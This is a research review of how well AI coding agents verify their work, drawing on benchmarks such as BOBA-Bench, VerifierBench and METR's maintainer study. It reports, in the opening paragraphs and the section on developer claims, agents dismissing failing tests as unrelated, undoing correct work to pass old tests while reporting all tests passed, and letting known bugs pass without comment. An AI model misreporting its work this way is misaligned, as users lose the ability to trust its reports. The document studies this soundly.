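In at least 43 of the 300 misses, the agent already had direct evidence of the problem. Its own test output listed a test that later failed in the official grading, and that test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it. Agents in *FeatureArc* likewise tended to dismiss failing tests as unrelated to their work.

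The result is similar across 55,487 submissions by all ten agents. Of those that followed a passing test run, 8.3% were misses, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

A test suite can also lead an agent to undo correct work. In the lkml project, an early request specified output with no colon after a name, but two older tests still required the colon. Two requests later, Claude Fable 5 was asked to add an unrelated function for lists. It saw the two tests fail and confirmed that they had also failed before its change. It then added the colon to make them pass and reported that all 87 tests passed. The developers had updated these tests, but the benchmark hid the updated versions. An agent working in a well-maintained project would therefore be less likely to make this mistake.

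### Asking another agent to review the work

If agents don't notice their own mistakes, a user might ask another agent to look for them. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished implementations. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests but did not know which model had written the code.

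They were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

| Reviewers | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Claude, GLM and Kimi models | 77–95% | 1–8% |
| Three GPT models | 40–55% | 42–58% |

The GPT models rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code, so their rejections were weak evidence that the code was wrong. They accepted wrong code less often, but that doesn't necessarily mean they reviewed more carefully.

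The GPT models were much more lenient with their own work than with other models'. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models', but they also rejected far fewer of their own correct ones. Having a GPT model review another model's code therefore made the reviews stricter but not much more accurate.

The reviewers had a hard task because the wrong implementations contained errors that their authors had already missed. Some of these implementations may have been acceptable and failed only because a hidden test was too strict. That was true of 17% of failures in general. If the same share applied here, correcting the labels would raise the reviewers' accuracy by at most about eight points.

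Reviewers did better in a smaller experiment. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches for Django. All the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Over 810 reviews at three effort settings, the models rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones. At those rates, they would be right about 66% of the time on an equal mix of correct and wrong patches.

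Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, so more effort seemed to help. However, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. When Shen and colleagues excluded these patches, they could no longer show that high effort caught more errors than low effort. Even if the benefit is real, a reviewer that accepts 45% of wrong patches can't replace a reliable test.

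### One message and one repair

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* also tested a judge with access to the hidden tests. If any of the chain's hidden tests failed after a request, the agent received the specification again and a message that external verification had failed, with no details of what was wrong. The agent then had one chance to repair the code, in a new conversation, before the next request. It had no chance to make repairs after the twentieth request.

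This raised average completion from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten agents, and for three of them it was too small to rule out chance.

The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point, even if the agent fixed it later. This share rose for every agent, by 3 to 9 percentage points, and the average went from about 35% to 41%. The researchers attribute the rise to the new conversation, in which the agent has to work out again how the code should work before it can fix it.

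A successful repair appears to remove the danger that a miss poses to later work. In the runs with one conversation per chain, the five models repaired 29% to 45% of their misses after one message. After a successful repair, the next request failed in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model, roughly as often as after a request that had passed the first time. When the repair did not work, the next request failed in 23% to 31% of cases. Part of this difference may arise because agents are better at repairing mistakes on easier parts of a project.

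### Whether the verdict or the extra attempt helps

The message gives the agent both a correct verdict and another attempt. In one control, the researchers restarted the agent in a new conversation on the same broken code without the message, and it succeeded no more often on the next request. But the agent went straight to that request, so it never got to retry the one it had failed.

A separate experiment on 100 chains is more informative because it included false alarms. The researchers also sent the rejection message after some correct submissions, chosen at random. If the extra attempt alone explained the benefit, the false alarms should have done no harm. But Claude Opus 5.5 completed 69% of the chains with no messages, 76% with accurate ones, and 67% when half of its correct submissions were also rejected. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the verdict being right.

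Occasional false alarms matter less. With one conversation per chain, wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by 2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and had no effect for GPT-6 Astra. Users who occasionally report a fault that isn't there would still help. But the GPT reviewers rejected about half of the correct code and accepted about half of the wrong code, so an agent that acted on their verdicts would probably gain little or nothing.

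### Naming the failing test

The researchers also tried adding the names of the failing tests to the message, and compared this with the plain message, sent once or repeated after every failed repair. The agent still could not see the tests, but a name such as `test_argument_decorator` gives it a good idea of where to look.

| Agent | Plain message, once | Plain message, repeated | Failing tests named, once |
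|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one conversation | 30.0% repaired | 53.9% after eight rounds | 46.4% repaired |
| Kimi K3, one conversation | 29.5% repaired | 58.7% after eight rounds | 46.8% repaired |
| Claude Opus 5.5, new conversations | 16.8% repaired | 28.8% after four rounds | 44.5% repaired |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, new conversations | 12.6% repaired | 14.4% after four rounds | 37.1% repaired |

Naming the tests once raised the repair rate by 16 to 28 points. Telling the agent only that it had failed took three or four rounds to match this with one conversation per chain, and four rounds were not enough with new conversations. A test's name can correct the agent's understanding of the request. Without it, the agent must find the mistake using the same understanding that led to it.

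As with other supplied tests, part of the gain may come from revealing requirements that the specification left out. Telling the models which tests were failing also led to more damage. Claude Opus 5.5 broke a working test in 12.0% of repairs with this information and in 7.2% without it. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 12.6% and 4.9%. The researchers measured only the repairs in this comparison, so they do not know how much naming the tests would help models complete whole chains.

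Few users have a set of hidden tests, but they can try a feature and describe what went wrong. The researchers recommend doing this before asking for anything that builds on the feature. This check is far less complete than the hidden tests in the experiment. In the cleo example, a user who tried the decorators together would have found nothing wrong.

### A separate grader with a rubric

A model with a rubric can provide the outside verdict on a slide deck or a written report. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes such a system in Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents. The user writes a rubric with specific criteria, such as requiring a file to contain a price column with numeric values. When the agent finishes, a separate grader scores each criterion in its own context window, so that the agent's choices and reasoning do not influence the grader. It explains what passed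 and failed, and the agent revises its work. By default, this can happen three times, and the user can raise the limit to 20.

Anthropic reports that the approach improved task success by up to 10 points in internal tests, but its descriptions of what produced the gain differ. The figure first appeared in *Claude Managed Agents*, the announcement of the service, and came from tests of "structured file generation" that used a standard prompting loop for comparison. The announcement credits the gain to the service as a whole. It describes Claude as evaluating its own work against the user's success criteria and does not mention a separate grader.

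Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) attributes a gain of the same size to the feature that includes the grader. It also reports that task success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, credits the separate grader specifically, but links to the original announcement as the source.

Anthropic sells this service, charging for tokens plus $0.08 per hour of agent runtime, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Neither announcement gives the number of tasks or explains how Anthropic decided whether a file was a success. If Anthropic used the same rubric that guided the revisions, the agent was revising its work against the criteria used to score it. The 10-point figure is also the largest gain, and the average may be much smaller.

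A gain of this size is believable. The grader's feedback identifies which criteria the agent failed, which is closer to naming the failing tests than to simply rejecting the work. Its task may also be easier than that of the code reviewers in BOBA-Bench, since many criteria for a document can be checked by opening the file. But the published results do not show that a separate grader is necessary. The agent also had a written rubric and several chances to revise, and either could explain the improvement. To isolate the grader's contribution, Anthropic would need to compare this setup with one in which the agent applied the same rubric to its own work for the same number of rounds.

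## Comparisons across model generations

AI companies released new models every few weeks in 2026, so findings about an older model may no longer apply to newer ones. Readers can't check this by comparing scores from different studies, because the tasks, harnesses and standards differ. The useful comparisons come from a single research team running several generations under the same conditions.

A newer model may catch more errors from a fixed set without catching a larger share of its own mistakes, because stronger models tend to make mistakes that are harder to find. The gap between how well models do the work and how well they check it can therefore stay the same or grow, even as both skills improve.

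### Verifiers written by successive models

VerifierBench, in which agents write verifiers from a task description, includes two or more model generations from each of four companies. Yin and colleagues ran all the models on the same 222 tasks in the Pi harness. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Valid solutions passed | Invalid solutions failed | Attacks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 9.7% | 22.2 |
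| GPT-5.5 | 61.6% | 85.1% | 9.9% | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% | 52.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 62.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.5% | 82.7% | 4.6% | 35.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 4.0% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 13.2% | 35.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 27.4% | 95.4% | 6.8% | 22.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 57.0% | 89.9% | 11.4% | 46.8 |

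Each newer model scored higher than its predecessor. The score rose by 40 points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra, of which 32 came from accepting more valid solutions and 7.5 from rejecting more invalid ones. The Kimi and Gemini gains came almost entirely from accepting more valid solutions. Doubao's verifiers improved even more on valid solutions but got worse at rejecting invalid ones.

These figures probably understate how much better the newer verifiers are at catching wrong work, because verifiers that fail everything get full marks on invalid solutions. Suppose these useless verifiers account for 90% of the valid solutions that each model failed to pass. GPT-5.1 would then have written one for about 58% of the tasks, and its remaining verifiers would have failed only

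(87.1 − 58.3) / (100 − 58.3) ≈ 69%

of invalid solutions. The same calculation gives about 92% for GPT-6 Astra. The 90% is a guess in GPT-5.1's case, and if some of its verifiers crashed instead, the 69% would be too low. But GPT-5.1 clearly got much of its credit for rejecting wrong work from verifiers that rejected all work.

The same effect may explain why the newer Kimi, Gemini and Doubao verifiers passed more attacks.

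Each model wrote only one set of verifiers, so the smaller steps may be due to chance. A verifier usually passes either all of a task's valid solutions or none, so the share passed is roughly like the result of 222 yes-or-no trials, with a margin of error of about six points either way. The drop from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol on valid solutions is within that margin, but the rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra is far outside it. The order can also depend on the harness. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5, though GPT-6 Astra scored well above both. The Gemini pair is also harder to interpret because it compares a Pro model with a later Flash model.

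### Completing chains of requests

VerifierBench includes only one Claude model. The best source for comparing successive Claude models is *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, in which agents worked through chains of 20 requests without learning whether their code had passed the hidden tests.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Chains completed | Completed with no mistake on the way | Chains in which a working test broke |
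|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |

The large improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is well beyond chance, but the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is borderline. On their first attempts, Opus 5 completed 170 of the 280 chains and Opus 5.5 completed 187 (p = 0.036, before any correction for the 45 pairs of models that the researchers compared). GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is just as uncertain (p = 0.049), and GPT-6.1 Sol was not clearly different from either.

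Long chains magnify small improvements. Opus 4.8 made its first mistake at a rate of about 6% per request, and Opus 5 at about 3%. Over 20 requests, these rates give

0.94²⁰ ≈ 29% and 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

of chains without a mistake, close to what the researchers observed. A user who gives an agent one request at a time would notice a much smaller difference between the two models.

The newer Opus models completed more chains because they submitted correct work more often, not because they recovered from more errors. The share of chains that went wrong and recovered by the end stayed at about 11 or 12% for all three models. But an agent tests and revises its code before submitting, so a correct submission may reflect better code, better checking or both, and chain completion alone can't distinguish between them.

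Memorisation is another possible explanation. Given the beginning of a passage from the developers' solutions, Opus 4.8 reproduced the rest almost word for word in 4.9% of cases, Opus 5 in 14.1% and Opus 5.5 in 19.2%. The researchers found no clear sign that models did better on projects they had memorised, but the uncertainty is large, with an interval for Opus 5 that runs from 5 points worse to 22 points better.

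### Catching a fixed set of mistakes

The review experiment in the same paper isolates checking better because every model judged the same implementations, so the newer models did not face harder mistakes than the older ones. The last column of the table below shows how often a reviewer accepted the correct implementation in a pair and rejected the wrong one.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs told apart |
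|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |

The share of pairs that Opus told apart roughly doubled with each release, but even Opus 5.5 accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong code.

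The newer GPT models were stricter but not more accurate. GPT-6 Astra rejected more wrong code than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also rejected more correct code, and it distinguished correct from wrong code in fewer pairs. Its higher chain completion is therefore unlikely to come from being better at finding mistakes in finished work. In VerifierBench, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra was clearly the better checker. One difference between the studies is that Yin and colleagues deliberately constructed most of their invalid solutions, whereas the wrong implementations here contained mistakes that the agents had missed when writing them.

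Over two generations, Opus improved much less at catching mistakes in its own code than in other models' code. Opus 4.8 accepted about 95% of all wrong implementations, with similar rates for its own and other models'. Opus 5 accepted 94% of its own and 88% of other models', and Opus 5.5 accepted 91% and 75%.

Some of this difference may come from selection. A model that is better at checking its work catches more of its mistakes before submission, so the ones that remain are harder to find.

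Newer Opus models were also better at repairs. When a message told them that verification had failed, Opus 4.8 repaired 36% of the newly failing tests by the next request, Opus 5 repaired 43% and Opus 5.5 repaired 60%. Without a message, the figures were 22%, 26% and 30%, so most of the improvement depended on the models being told about the failure. The message raised chain completion by 6.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 7.1 points for Opus 5.5, so the newer model benefited at least as much from an outside check.

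In every generation, the agents' own tests were a poor guide to whether their work was correct. Across the ten models, 4.2% to 12.6% of all submissions failed the hidden tests for the new request, compared with 3.8% to 12.2% of submissions that followed a passing test run. A user can still put more trust in a newer model that reports success, but mainly because its work is more often correct in the first place.

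### A gap that may widen

*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) concludes that the gap grows as models improve. Jain had models from two companies answer 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Each model produced eight solutions per problem and then chose the one it judged best.

GPT-5.4-mini found the correct answer at least once on 54.7% of the problems but chose it on only 41.9%. It recovered 36% of the possible improvement over a single answer, while Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43%. Whichever model found correct answers more often also had the larger absolute gap between finding and choosing them, and Jain concludes that the gap widens with capability.

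Two models from different companies are too few to show a trend, and they are not successive generations. The absolute gap can also widen while a model gets better at choosing among its answers. GPT-5.4-mini's figures imply that perfect choices would have added about 20 points. It missed 12.8 of them, so it recovered a little over a third. A model with 30 points to gain would miss 17 even if it recovered 43% of them.

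Jain also tested outside judges against the generator's own choices. A stronger model from the other company chose better by 3.5 points, and a weaker one chose worse by 2.3 points. With 86 problems, these are differences of three problems and two problems. The direction is plausible, since a weak judge may reject good answers it does not understand, but the result needs a larger test.

Other work gives better reasons to expect a lasting gap. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed models through training, which avoids comparing unrelated models. As the models got better at solving a task, they did not improve correspondingly at verifying answers to it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that solve more problems are generally also better at judging answers, but gain little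 from judging their own.

Part of the explanation is that stronger models' mistakes are harder to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 looked for errors in their own and each other's step-by-step mathematics. All three found errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on its own work. In the recorded terminal runs, the four strongest agents similarly caught a smaller share of their wrong first solutions than the weakest did.

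In RubricBench, GPT-5.1 judged responses 8 points more accurately than GPT-4o-mini when each model used its own rubrics. Human rubrics would have added 28 points for GPT-5.1 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, so accuracy improved with both kinds of rubric while the gap between them stayed about the same.

### Tests and maintainers

Most measurements of models' progress in coding depend on hidden tests. These measurements overstate the progress if newer models improve faster on the tests than by the standards of the people who decide whether to accept their code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this in models from 2024 and 2025.

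In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 patches that the projects had originally accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

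Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the test scores. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, but others because they broke existing code or did not fix the problem.

The maintainers' scores also rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error of 5.5 points makes this weak evidence of a trend. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects the maintainers' scores rose faster. The results give no sign that the gap was narrowing, but they don't establish that it was widening.

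Neither score is a good measure of the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. Approval hardly rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality.

METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgment. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said that such gaps close quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a later model would reach 50 minutes by the maintainers' standard in 8 to 16 months. But its test-based horizon would also have grown, so the ratio between the two could stay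 the same.

Later studies have mostly used stricter tests instead of maintainers. The audit in SWE-PROOF lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by about as much as the gap METR found, but this similarity means little because the audit looked for differences in behaviour, while the maintainers also judged style. The code-review constraints in *SWE-Gate* are closer to what maintainers want, but its results also come from tests. None of these studies extends METR's series to the models of 2026.

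### What developers report

Anthropic has said that several recent models check their work better, and it gave a figure for Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a modest but tangible improvement* reports that, in Anthropic's own coding evaluations, the model let bugs pass without comment about a quarter as often as Opus 4.7. A model could achieve this by disclosing more of the flaws it already knows of, without finding any more. The remaining error rate could also still be high, and in BOBA-Bench's reviews Opus 4.8 accepted more wrong code than any of the other nine models.

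The evidence for Claude Opus 5 is more anecdotal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* quotes a customer whose benchmark had the model build web pages. The model opened its pages in a browser at desktop and phone widths, noticed that a product and a checkout button were out of view, and fixed both before handing over the work. This is a good check because it tests what a visitor would see, but the quotation does not indicate how often the model works this way.

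Independent results support some improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Opus 5 told more pairs apart in BOBA-Bench, and it scored about 13 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the test-writing tasks in SWE Atlas when both ran in the same harness.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic advises developers to drop verification instructions written for earlier models because they make Opus 5 check too much. This advice concerns how much the model checks, not how well. In BOBA-Bench, the median number of model calls per chain, for all work including checks, rose from 367 with Opus 4.8 to 401 with Opus 5. It fell to 216 with Opus 5.5, which completed the most chains.
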